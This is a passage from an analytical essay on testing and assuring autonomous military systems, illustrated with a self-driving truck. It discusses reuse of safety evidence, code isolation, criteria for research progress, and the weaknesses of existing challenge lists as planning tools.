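The comparison helps because a precedent applies only if the new case is similar enough. Suppose the army puts the truck's software into a taller vehicle with the same brakes and weight. The braking results probably carry over, but the detection results may not, because the camera now captures pedestrians from a different angle. Testers can judge this only if the first programme recorded the camera's height, which it had no reason to do for its own testing.

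Reuse within one programme is easier. The department recommends code isolation, which means keeping safety-critical software separate so that changes to less important parts need only limited testing. If 40 of the truck's 52 updates a year affected only isolated functions such as the map display, testers could skip 40 simulation runs of 25 hours each, saving 1,000 hours a year. Isolation would not help when the developer retrains the vision network, since braking decisions depend on what the network detects.

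Some of the tools the group wanted now exist. The department's guidebook entry on assurance cases refers readers to published templates for autonomous systems and to NASA software for recording and managing cases. The entry gives no example of a programme that avoided tests by reusing another programme's evidence, so it is unclear how much these tools have reduced the duplication.

### What counts as progress

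Under the strict criterion Tate proposed, research in this field counts as progress if it improves testers' ability to make convincing assurance cases for autonomous systems. Other work does not count for nearly as much, "at least not immediately".

This rules out some impressive work. A faster simulator would not qualify until someone had shown that its results apply to the real truck, and a tool that explains the truck's decisions would qualify only if its explanations were accurate. Tate cares about the reasons for a machine's behaviour as well as the results, because good reasons are more likely to carry over to situations nobody has tested.

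The word "convincing" is the weak point, because a well-written case could persuade an official without any improvement in the evidence. Discovering that the truck's camera and its backup sensor fail in the same fog would clearly be progress, yet it would make the existing case less convincing. The criterion works better if it means that officials become more confident in dependable systems and less confident in undependable ones. Tate would probably accept this revision, since he wants evidence to support every argument, but the revised criterion is hard to measure before a system has been in service for some time.

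### Whether the lists work as planning tools

A manager would struggle to plan a programme from the lists because they do not rank the challenges by priority, give few measures of how serious each one is, and set no conditions for declaring one solved. The working group's strategy covered 2015 to 2018, but its five goals had no targets or deadlines, so nobody could have checked at the end of 2018 whether defence research had met them. Tate's briefing lists nine "immediate research priorities" without ranking them.

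The compilers can reply that they wrote the lists to guide research and training, not to plan programmes. The conditions for considering a challenge resolved also depend on the system. Missing one obstacle in a thousand might be acceptable for a slow truck on a closed road, but not for an armed aircraft over a city.

That is a good defence of IDA's course, whose students need to recognise problems in systems that do not exist yet. It is less persuasive for the working group's strategy, because research funders need to know when to move their money elsewhere. The group could have set modest measures, such as the number of programmes that had reused another programme's evidence. The defence is partly persuasive for the guidebook, which could not set pass marks for every system but could have indicated which of the 21 methods for safety to try first when money is short.

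A planner can get most of what the lists lack by writing the assurance case first and then checking it against them. The gaps in the truck's case already suggest priorities, and each gap can have its own closing condition, such as a set number of encounters in rain. But the case doesn't cover software updates or enemies, and a planner focused on braking distances could easily overlook both. Reading IDA's ten headings would reveal the omissions in a minute or two.
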